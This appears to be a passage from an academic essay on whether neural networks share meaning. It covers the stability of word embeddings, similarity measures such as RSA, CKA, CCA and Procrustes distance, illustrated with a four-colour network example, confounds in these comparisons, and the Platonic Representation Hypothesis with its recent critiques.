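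Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a model can be unstable. Absolute instability is change in a word's coordinates, while differential instability is change in its distances from other words. They argue that only differential instability threatens communication. One reason to agree is that a neural model that starts from random weights gives every word different coordinates each time it is trained, as Musil (2020) notes in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. To track relative position, Grindrod and colleagues listed each word's nearest neighbours. Like distance correlation, these lists also allow comparison between spaces with different numbers of axes.

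One model was built from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. The model counted which words occurred within ten places of each other. It was then rebuilt with Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place" added, which increased the corpus by about 0.3%. A larger test used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting words from the surrounding words. One copy was trained on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words), and another on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (about 21 million more words). Neighbour lists are reported for four words.

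| Word | Uses in the original corpus | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours that stayed on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | very common | not given | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

Every similarity score for "know" changed slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for instance, rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528. "Glass" had been close to "chandeliers" and "prisms" in Stein's novel, but its nearest neighbours afterwards were "saucer", "waiter" and "table", which fit the café setting of Hemingway's story. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. They consider the remaining instability an advantage because a theory of meaning should reflect changes like the one in "glass".

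The general direction is plausible, and they cite Antoniak and Mimno's earlier finding that larger corpora tend to give more stable models. But four words are too few to establish a proportion, and none of the four is common but inconsistently used, so the experiment doesn't separate consistency from frequency. They acknowledge that Word2vec's training is partly random, but they didn't retrain it on the unchanged Wikipedia articles to see how much the lists vary by chance, so some of the change in "atomism" may be noise.

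"Atomism" also fits the conclusion less well than the other words do. It was rare and its uses increased more than seventyfold, yet seven of its ten neighbours stayed the same. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that once the common words have settled into place, a rare word's position stays stable because its neighbours can no longer move much. This may explain more of the stability of large models than the word's own frequency does.

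The experiments are also an imperfect stand-in for two people talking. In each pair, the second corpus contains the whole of the first, so most of what the two models learned from was the same text. Neither the vet's experience nor the dog-walker's contains all of the other's. A closer test would train two models on separate corpora and compare the neighbours of "dog".

### Neighbours and the four jobs

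Relative position is useful for translation but not enough by itself. The two Word2vec models can have "could" as a shared neighbour of "can" only because both corpora spell it the same way. An English model and a French one would have hardly any neighbours in common, even for "cat" and "chat", until somebody supplied a dictionary or another way of lining up the spaces. Given a correct pairing of words, the distances could show which French word fits an English one best. Good translation tolerates small differences, so similar content may be enough for it.

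The evidence on composition comes from newer networks. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reviews tests of transformers on artificial-language sentences unlike those in their training. The transformers were almost perfect at handling familiar words in new positions, such as a word they had seen only as a subject appearing as an object. In work from 2022 they failed almost completely on new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting of prepositional phrases, but later researchers traced much of this failure to quirks in how the tests were written. A transformer gives "brown" a different vector in "brown dog" and "brown cat", so a system can combine words fairly well even when their vectors vary with context. But this doesn't show that it combines them by using closeness between vectors. Some transformers develop specialised circuits that store a value for a variable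 and look it up later, which is much nearer to the symbol processing that Fodor defended.

Explaining action is a matter of degree, and Grindrod and colleagues allow that communication might be too. If you cook marrowfat peas because I said I like peas, the small difference in what we meant by "peas" becomes a failure only when you serve them. In *When Does Communication Succeed?*, Pagin (2020) considers people who differ over whether the hand is part of the arm, and asks whether they can communicate successfully when the difference doesn't matter in context. There is also experimental evidence that relative position matters to communication. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, participants answered questions such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or to a dolphin. Some gave more weight than others to biological kinship, and this had consequences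 when people with different tendencies worked together on a matching task. So relative position can support rough generalisations about what people will do and how well they will understand one another, but exceptions like the zircon buyer will remain.

Relative position does not supply truth conditions. In Grindrod and colleagues' larger model, the second-nearest neighbour of "can" is "must", with a similarity of 0.89, but "you can leave" is often true when "you must leave" is false. In the Stein model, "know" and "think" have a similarity of 0.93, but people think many things they don't know. More text wouldn't obviously separate these pairs, since the words in each pair have similar grammar and subject matter and so appear in similar sentences. Musil discusses a stricter standard from the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, on which two expressions mean the same if and only if exchanging them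 never changes the truth of a sentence. "Can" and "must" fail this standard. Musil thinks one way of training Word2vec resembles it, but he notes that training provides no way to check which sentences in the corpus are true.

A holist can get truth conditions from something other than position in state space. Millière and Buckner describe the view that a language model's words refer to things because they inherit causal links from the people who wrote its training text. On that view, "dead" in a model's output applies to the dead because of how people have used the word, even if its vector is very close to the one for "comatose".

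## Which differences between two networks should a comparison ignore?

Distance correlation ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall size, but not the stretching of a single unit. Laakso and Cottrell had in effect decided which differences between networks matter, and anyone who designs a similarity measure has to do the same. A change that doesn't affect the score is called an invariance of the measure. Fodor and Lepore's question of when two state spaces are the same comes up in practice as the choice of invariances, because that choice determines which networks count as perfectly alike.

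### Which changes leave a space the same?

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures, describe a layer's representation as a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. A researcher chooses a set of permitted transformations. Two tables are equivalent if a permitted transformation turns one into the other, and a suitable measure should treat equivalent tables as identical and all others as different. The survey lists six kinds of transformation:

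| Transformation | What it does | Effect on the distances between stimuli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering | Lists the units in a different order | None |
| Rotation or reflection | Turns or flips the whole pattern of points | None |
| Shift | Adds a constant to each unit's activations | None |
| Uniform rescaling | Multiplies every activation by the same positive number | All change by the same factor |
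| Invertible linear map | Combines rotations with stretching by different amounts in different directions | Can change almost freely |
| Affine map | Combines an invertible linear map with a shift | Can change almost freely |

Which of these differences to ignore depends on what the axes stand for. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating that space would destroy the axis's meaning, so two such spaces that differ by a rotation are not equivalent. In Fodor and Lepore's terms, a comparison that ignores rotations treats the axes as neural dimensions, so it is unsuitable for anyone who thinks they are semantic dimensions.

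A measure that ignores the order of units can also miss differences between output layers. Suppose that, given the same picture, one network assigns probability 1 to "dog" and another assigns probability 1 to "cat". Their output activations are the same apart from the order of the units, so the measure would find no difference between them.

### One stretched unit, six measures

The four-colour network A from the earlier example has two units and places red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 0), green at (0, 2) and blue at (1, 2). Multiplying the first unit's activations by 10 moves orange to (10, 0) and blue to (10, 2). Red is now close to green and far from orange. The distances are:

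| Pair | Network A | Stretched network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red and orange | 1 | 10 |
| red and green | 2 | 2 |
| red and blue | 2.24 | 10.20 |
| orange and green | 2.24 | 10.20 |
| orange and blue | 2 | 2 |
| green and blue | 1 | 10 |

The average distance is 1.75 in A and 7.40 in the stretched network. The distance correlation is −3.88 / √(1.72 × 87.50) = −3.88 / 12.28, or about −0.32. It is negative because the closest pairs in A are almost the furthest apart in the stretched network.

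Distance correlation is one version of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed for neuroscience. They wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which model unit corresponded to which recording channel. RSA avoids this problem by computing a table of dissimilarities between stimuli for each system and comparing the tables. Kriegeskorte's 2015 workshop slides, *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, list Laakso and Cottrell (2000) among the method's sources.

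Researchers using RSA have to choose how to calculate the dissimilarities and how to compare the tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. If we keep the distances above but correlate their ranks, the score for the stretched network rises from −0.32 to 0.5. Red and blue, and orange and green, are the most distant pairs in both networks, and the ranks don't reflect that another pair's distance has gone from 1 to 10.

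Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the dissimilarity between two activation patterns as 1 minus their correlation. Computing the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units. Rotating the axes changes that average, so this popular form of RSA doesn't ignore rotations, although distance correlation does.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) replaces distances with dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, and named Laakso and Cottrell's work among the studies they built on. The first step is to subtract each unit's average activation. If *X* and *Y* are the resulting tables for the two networks, then

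CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* is the sum, over all stimuli, of the activation of a unit in one network times the activation of a unit in the other. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In A, the two units' centred activations for red, orange, green and blue are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). The sum of products is 1 for the first unit with itself, 4 for the second with itself and 0 for the two with each other. The same sums are 100, 4 and 0 within the stretched network, and 10, 4 and 0 between the two networks. CKA is therefore (10² + 4²) / (√(1² + 4²) × √(100² + 4²)) = 116 / (4.12 × 100.08), or about 0.28. A score of 1 would mean that the representations were equivalent.

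Procrustes distance measures how far apart two patterns of points remain after one is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖ over all rotations and reflections *Q*. Here no rotation helps, and the distance is 9. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit. Procrustes distance also counts overall size as a difference. Network B in the earlier example has exactly twice the distances of A, and its Procrustes distance from A is 2.24 although its distance correlation with A is 1. Some versions first scale both tables to the same overall size and report an angle, which is 0 degrees for A and B and 52 degrees for A and the stretched network.

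Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how far two networks agree about which stimuli are closest to each stimulus. For a chosen number *k*, the researcher lists a stimulus's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, divides the number of stimuli on both lists by the number on either, and averages over the stimuli. With *k* = 1, the overlap between A and the stretched network is 0, because red's nearest neighbour changes from orange to green and the other three colours' nearest neighbours also change. With *k* = 2, the overlap is 1, because in both networks each colour's list leaves out only the diagonally opposite colour. The difference is this extreme because there are only four stimuli, but researchers are also free to choose *k* in larger comparisons.

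Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive, because it ignores every affine map. It finds the weighted sum of one network's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Multiplying a unit by 10 doesn't affect its correlation with anything, so each unit of A correlates perfectly with its stretched counterpart and the score is 1.

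Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of unimportant directions. Singular vector CCA first drops the directions in which activations vary least, usually keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. If we had multiplied the first unit by 100 instead of 10, that unit would account for 99.96% of the variance, and the method would discard the second unit before the comparison. Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of one network's activations.

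Linear predictivity treats the comparison as a prediction problem. It fits each unit in *X* as a weighted sum of the units in *Y* and reports the share of the variance that the best fit explains:

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *YW*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

Here *W* is the table of weights, and the minimum is over all possible weights. The score for A and the stretched network is 1 in both directions, but in general it depends on which network is used to predict the other. The earlier three-unit network, whose four points form an irregular tetrahedron, predicts A's activations perfectly, whereas A explains only about 80% of the three-unit network's variance. The three units switch between 0 and 2.61, 0 and 3.03, and 0 and 4.27, so they account for about 20%, 27% and 53% of that variance. A's two units can reproduce the second and third exactly, but they explain none of the variance in the first, which responds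 equally to orange and green and not to red or blue.

| Measure | Score for A and the stretched network | Does it ignore uniform rescaling? | Does it ignore stretching one unit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance correlation | −0.32 | Yes | No |
| RSA with ranked distances | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | 0.28 | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | 9 (0 is a perfect match) | No | No |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
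| Canonical correlation | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Linear predictivity | 1 | Yes | Only in the network that does the predicting |

### Should a stretched unit count?

The best reason to ignore the stretch is that the rest of the network can undo it. If the first unit is ten times as active but its outgoing weights are a tenth as large, every unit in the next layer receives the same input. Many modern networks use units whose activation equals their total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In such a network, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every stimulus. Network A and its stretched version could therefore be parts of two networks that behave identically.

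Kornblith and colleagues argue that a comparison shouldn't ignore every invertible linear map, though they see the appeal of doing so. Training is sensitive to the scale of activations, because gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar directions of large variation, and so similar distances between stimuli. We wouldn't expect this similarity if scale were only an accident of how a network is written down. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common training technique, applies an invertible linear map to activations and changes how the network behaves, so it isn't clear that a measure should ignore such maps.

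Scale also matters if the system is noisy. Suppose every unit's activation fluctuates by about 1 from one occasion to the next. Network A would then often confuse red with orange, which are 1 apart, while the stretched network would rarely do so. Brains are noisy, so the stretch could affect what an animal can tell apart. In neuroscience, *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* makes the related point that the full table of distances captures the information available to any linear decoder, a procedure that reads a property off a weighted sum of activations.

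Kornblith and colleagues show that a comparison that ignores both rotations and the stretching of single units ignores every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. A comparison that ignores stretching but not every invertible linear map therefore cannot also ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues report a version of CKA for networks with the kind of unit just described. It ignores only the linear changes that such units allow the network to compensate for.

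The stretch is a problem for Churchland, who held in 1998 that a shared content is a shared position in a pattern of distances. Red's neighbours are different colours in the two networks, so he would have to say that red represents something different in the stretched network, even if that network's outgoing weights cancel the change and its behaviour never differs. He could instead say that distances matter only to the extent that later processing responds to them. That would fit the networks' identical behaviour, but it would move his theory towards his 1993 proposal to compare patterns by their effects.

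Researchers have tried to settle which measure is best by testing whether each one finds a similarity they already expect. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different starting weights and asked whether each measure could match a layer of one network with the same layer of another. CKA could do this reliably, unlike the earlier measures. This is good evidence that CKA is useful, though the test assumes that corresponding layers ought to be the most similar.

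Another check on a similarity measure uses the networks' outputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different answers, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Barring that exception, a measure that finds every layer alike has missed a difference. The check doesn't work in reverse, because networks that give the same answers can represent their inputs quite differently. Neither check can show whether the similarity a measure finds is similarity of content.

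### Few inputs, dominant directions and outliers

A permissive measure can find a perfect match between networks that aren't similar. An affine map can carry any four points that don't lie in one plane onto any other four such points. CCA ignores affine maps, so if the only stimuli are four colours, it gives a score of 1 to every pair of three-unit networks whose points don't lie in one plane, even if one network puts red next to orange and the other puts red next to blue. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure ignoring all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are stimuli, provided that the activations are not redundant. Some image-recognition networks have more units in a layer than there are pictures in their training set, so comparing them meaningfully with such a measure would take more pictures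 than training them did.

Linear predictivity fails for the same reason. When we predict a unit's activations from three other units, we can adjust three weights and a constant, which is enough to fit any four activations exactly. Researchers can guard against this by scoring the prediction on stimuli they didn't use for the fit. CKA has a milder version of the problem. Klabunde and colleagues report that recent work recommends a corrected way of calculating it, especially when there are fewer stimuli than units.

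Measures that depend on scale can go wrong in the opposite way, by reflecting only the directions with the largest differences. In the stretched network, the first unit accounts for 96% of the variance. Suppose another network has the same first unit, but its second unit responds equally to red and blue instead of to green and blue. Its points are red (0, 2), orange (10, 0), green (0, 0) and blue (10, 2). The second units of the two networks are uncorrelated, yet linear CKA is 10,000 / 10,016, or 0.998, and distance correlation is 0.999. CCA gives 0.5, which is a fairer summary if the second unit matters as much to the network as the first. If the second unit is only noise, the higher scores are fairer.

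One unusual stimulus can have a similar effect. If black is added to the four colours and produces the activations (0, 100) in both network A and the stretched network, it is about 100 away from every other colour in both. These four long distances outweigh the six short ones. The distance correlation rises from −0.32 to 0.998, and linear CKA rises from 0.28 to above 0.999, although the activations for the other colours haven't changed. Nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 rises only to 0.2, because black is one stimulus in five. This example doesn't show how often real comparisons contain such stimuli, but it does show that anyone who reads a high score as a general similarity should check whether a few stimuli produced it.

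### The same distances from different properties

Even a well-behaved measure with plenty of stimuli can mislead a researcher about what two systems are responding to. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that classifies objects by how shiny they are and another that classifies them by shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. For objects like these, the two systems would have similar tables of distances even though they use different properties.

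Their first simulation compares two systems whose workings are fully known. In one, the similarity of two stimuli depends on the straight-line distance between them in the input space, while in the other it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The inputs were 100 points in two clusters. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart and lay in very different directions from the origin, so the two systems had highly correlated geometries. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were just as far apart but lay in the same direction, and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. A researcher who had used only the first set of inputs would have concluded that the systems worked in much the same way.

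The later studies used image-recognition networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network normally on photographs from ten categories. They trained others on copies of the photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. In one set of copies, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between the categories in the normal network, with a correlation above 0.9. In a second set, the positions were unrelated to those distances, and in a third they followed the reverse pattern. All the networks trained on these copies relied entirely on the pixel. They classified new photographs perfectly with the pixel and no better than chance without it.

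On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the network with matched positions and the normal network was about as high as the scores between two normally trained networks. The scores for the other two placements were much lower. On photographs without the pixel, all three scores were low.

Dujmović and colleagues then did the same with brain recordings. They used 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to macaques while recording from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small white patch, placed according to the distances between the monkeys' neural responses, matched the macaques as well as a normally trained network did. In the final study they placed the pixels by hand instead of copying a brain's geometry. They followed an ordinary hierarchy, with animate things nearer to one another than to inanimate things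 and faces nearer to faces than to bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain responses as well as a network that had learned from natural photographs. Random placements gave significantly lower scores.

The hierarchy result is the most worrying. Many properties, such as colour, texture and outline, probably make dogs and cats more like each other than like ships, so a network that uses one of these properties could resemble a brain that uses another. But Dujmović and colleagues deliberately added the misleading pixels to their images, and they say that their results don't show whether such confounds produced the published similarities between brains and networks. They recommend testing systems on a wider range of stimuli, including ones for which two accounts predict different results. They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometries, not to RSA itself.

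A different kind of remedy is to adjust the measure. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) offers versions of RSA and CKA that try to remove the effect of confounds. It also proves that the adjusted versions still ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, so the adjustment doesn't change which transformations are permitted.

Dujmović and colleagues connect their findings to Fodor and Lepore's criticism of holism. They say this criticism was important in the development of RSA, but that RSA's present users mostly ignore it. A causal theorist would say that the normal network represents dogs and the other represents a white dot in a certain place. By Churchland's 1998 criterion, the two networks share their contents if we test them on photographs that contain the dots. Churchland could reply that we should also test them on photographs without the dots,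 where their geometries differ.

This is a good reply, but it makes shared content depend on a choice of stimuli. The vet and the dog-walker might have very similar geometries for photographs of dogs in a park and quite different ones for X-rays of dogs. To say whether they share the concept of a dog, we have to decide whether X-rays belong in the test. The problem of collateral information therefore arises for the choice of stimuli, as it did for the choice of axes.

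### What a claim of similarity has to specify

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a representation is incomplete until the researcher states which transformations count as mere changes of description. Their main target is the hypothesis that networks represent properties linearly, for example as directions in activation space. They think this is a family of different claims, and that to pick one out, a researcher has to specify the permitted transformations, the kind of mathematical object (such as a direction or a plane), the procedure that extracts it and the conclusion drawn about it. The conclusion must stay the same under every permitted transformation.

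One of Yao and colleagues' examples comes from work on why language models refuse some requests. Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to get a vector. They added this vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed the component of activations along its direction, where its length makes no difference. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues think each step was legitimate, but that the two uses involved different objects, which remain the same under different transformations.

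We can judge how strong a conclusion is by the full set of transformations that leave it intact. A CCA score stays the same under any invertible affine map. Linear CKA and agreement between nearest neighbours stay the same under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Procrustes distance stays the same only under shifts, rotations and reflections, because it depends on absolute size.

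On this standard, Churchland's theory was not quite the same as Laakso and Cottrell's. Churchland's formula counts a difference in overall size and Laakso and Cottrell's distance correlation ignores it, so the two measures give different results for networks A and B. To decide whether A and B share their colour contents, we need to know which measure is the criterion, and why a change of size should or shouldn't change content.

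A network's design partly determines which differences a comparison should ignore. Yao and colleagues hold that if the design allows a change in the weights that leaves all the outputs the same, any claim about the function the network computes must stay true after the change. Their main example is attention, the part of a transformer that compares a "query" vector from one position in a text with "key" vectors from others. Queries and keys affect the output only through their products. If we transform all the queries with an invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, the model therefore behaves exactly as before, but the angles between the keys may be very different. So a finding that two keys point in similar directions describes one set of weights, not the function those weights compute.

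The stretched network is a similar case if it has units that let the next layer cancel the stretch. Distance correlation then doesn't measure anything about the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is still a fact about the network we have. But they say that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. Some evidence of this exists for smaller networks. Laakso and Cottrell's and Townsend's networks mostly had similar distances when they shared an encoding and task but started from different weights, and Kornblith and colleagues saw the same tendency in larger image networks.

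Another objection is that stating the transformations only relabels assumptions researchers already make. Yao and colleagues answer that it makes a vague disagreement precise. For example, some researchers have found that unrelated concepts in language models correspond to perpendicular directions, and others reply that directions in a space with many axes are nearly perpendicular anyway. Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, so the two sides can at least argue about which measure is right.

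The same gap affects claims that separately trained models are coming to represent the world alike. Yao and colleagues point out that such a claim is almost trivially true if we ignore all linear differences and test with few inputs. If we ignore only shifts, rotations and reflections, models with different numbers of units and different training will generally fail the test. Existing studies mostly use measures that also ignore overall scale, but they seldom give a separate reason for this choice. Their results also hold only for the inputs they used, because two models can have the same neighbourhoods for one set of inputs and different ones for another.

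## Are separately trained models converging on one representation?

Much of the early work on measuring how alike networks are dealt only with computer vision (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Language models made it possible to compare a network that has processed only images with one that has processed only text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and argued that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their design, training data or kind of input.

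The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to the shadows, and think that models are recovering better and better representations of the things that cast them. Representational convergence is the claim that models' representations become more alike as the models grow more capable. The hypothesis also includes the claim that they are converging on a representation of the world behind the data, which could be false even if representational convergence is true.

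### Photographs and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and training data. They grouped the models by how well they handled a range of visual tasks, then measured how similarly the models in each group represented photographs of places. The most competent models had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

To compare vision and language, they gave vision models images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They measured neighbour overlap. For each image, they listed the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then calculated what share of the ten were on both lists. (The version described earlier divides instead by the number of items on at least one list.) The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours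 agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with one vision model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement, so the best pair of models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours on average. The usual test set for this comparison has 1,024 pairs, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance, or 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left it open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

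Some of the gap probably comes from the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten long image descriptions to various lengths. Agreement rose with the length of the description. This fits their suggestion that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. If so, a picture model and a text model would never agree completely in practice, since a caption can't convey everything about an eclipse and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

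All these models date from before mid-2024, and none is close to the current frontier. Huh and colleagues expected the next generation of models to be more alike, so the strongest test of their hypothesis would use newer models than they had.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, one of which is the number of tasks a model has to do. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer are also good enough for judging distance, reading signs and recognising faces, so fewer representations will work for a model that has to do more. Townsend's small face networks fit this idea, since they only had to tell ten people apart and arranged them in unrelated ways. The idea also implies that narrow systems need not converge, so a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its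 lane.

The second cause of convergence is capacity. If there is one best representation for a task, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it. Two large networks are therefore more likely to have similar representations than two small ones, which may each reach a different approximation.

This assumes that there is a single best representation. That is doubtful, because the stretched network from the last section does exactly what network A does with quite different distances, so success at the task can't favor one over the other. Huh and colleagues' third cause of convergence is a bias towards simplicity. Training tends to find simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well, partly because of techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights unless the task requires large ones.

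*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tests this directly in a very small case. It uses linear autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, with units that only compute weighted sums. Rescaling in one half of such a network can be undone in the other, as with the stretched unit and its outgoing weights. Under ordinary training from different random starts, none of 48 pairs of networks met the paper's thresholds for agreement on distances or neighbours, however many examples they learned from. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. So the data and the task alone didn't fix the geometry here, but adding a preference for small weights did, given enough examples.

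That supports the third cause, but it makes convergence depend on how developers choose to train. The setting is also very different from a language model. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks with two different objectives, on up to 500,000 pictures, the networks in all 64 pairs differed in which pictures they represented as neighbours, although a simplified model of such training had predicted a match.

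### Why larger models score higher by chance

The usual evidence for convergence is that similarity scores rise with the size or ability of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

The first reason is width, the number of units in a layer. The four-colour example shows the basic problem. Network A and its stretched version had a linear CKA of 0.28. If we pair the two networks' activations in all 24 possible ways, including wrong pairings such as red with blue, the average score is 0.42. The correct pairing scores below this average, so 0.28 is not evidence of similarity.

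Shi and colleagues give a formula for this chance level. The average CKA over all shuffles is

√(*D*ₐ × *D*ᵦ) / (*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of stimuli and *D*ₐ and *D*ᵦ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. Effective dimension measures how many directions the activations spread over. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 100 if it is equal in 100 directions. For network A it is 1.47 and for the stretched network 1.08, which gives the 0.42. With 1,024 stimuli, two unrelated layers with effective dimensions of 100 would have a chance CKA of about 0.10, and with effective dimensions of 300 it would be about 0.29. Wider layers have room for more directions, so wider models can look more alike for no interesting reason.

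The second reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 60-layer models give 3,600. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but the best chance score still rises with depth.

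Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each image with another image's caption, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. To correct for depth, they applied the same shuffle to every layer of a model and took the best score over all layer pairs each time, as they did with the real data.

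They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of models. The language models were from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models included versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. The table gives the correlation between a similarity score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
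| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of canonical correlation also lost its trend. Neighbour overlap kept its trend because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and stimuli, which are the same for every model. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with video networks, although only the larger video networks showed a clear increase in neighbour overlap.

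Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA sensitive only to distances between nearby points, and found no alignment after correction. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods and not on a shared overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

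This would be a serious loss for state-space semantics, because on Churchland's 1998 account contents match when distances match. If only neighbours agree, *dog* might be closest to *wolf* and *cat* in both models while its distances from everything else differ. But the figures in the table don't show that the overall agreement was an illusion. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are lower but still above zero, and a weaker trend is compatible with a steady amount of real similarity.

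### Does the correction go too far?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either change could explain the difference in results. To separate the two, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs into one network, like the shortest set of roads that connects every town. Two models agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links.

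You et al. compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. Shared links between inputs generally became more common as the models grew, and this trend remained after correcting for chance. They concluded that the agreement is global if we measure which inputs are related rather than how far apart they are.

They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts a link's credit to 39%, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to about 6%, and the increase with model size gradually flattened. Some of this decline is inevitable, because the strictest settings penalise almost any difference. Taken at face value, the results at milder settings suggest that the lengths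 of shared links often differ by only 10% or 20%. This closeness may not mean much, because most distances in a space with thousands of axes are similar anyway.

Shi and colleagues doubt that comparing minimum spanning trees adds much to comparing nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared ones in their own comparison, so a high tree score mostly reflects shared nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance in most model pairs, but it wasn't clear that they increased with model size.

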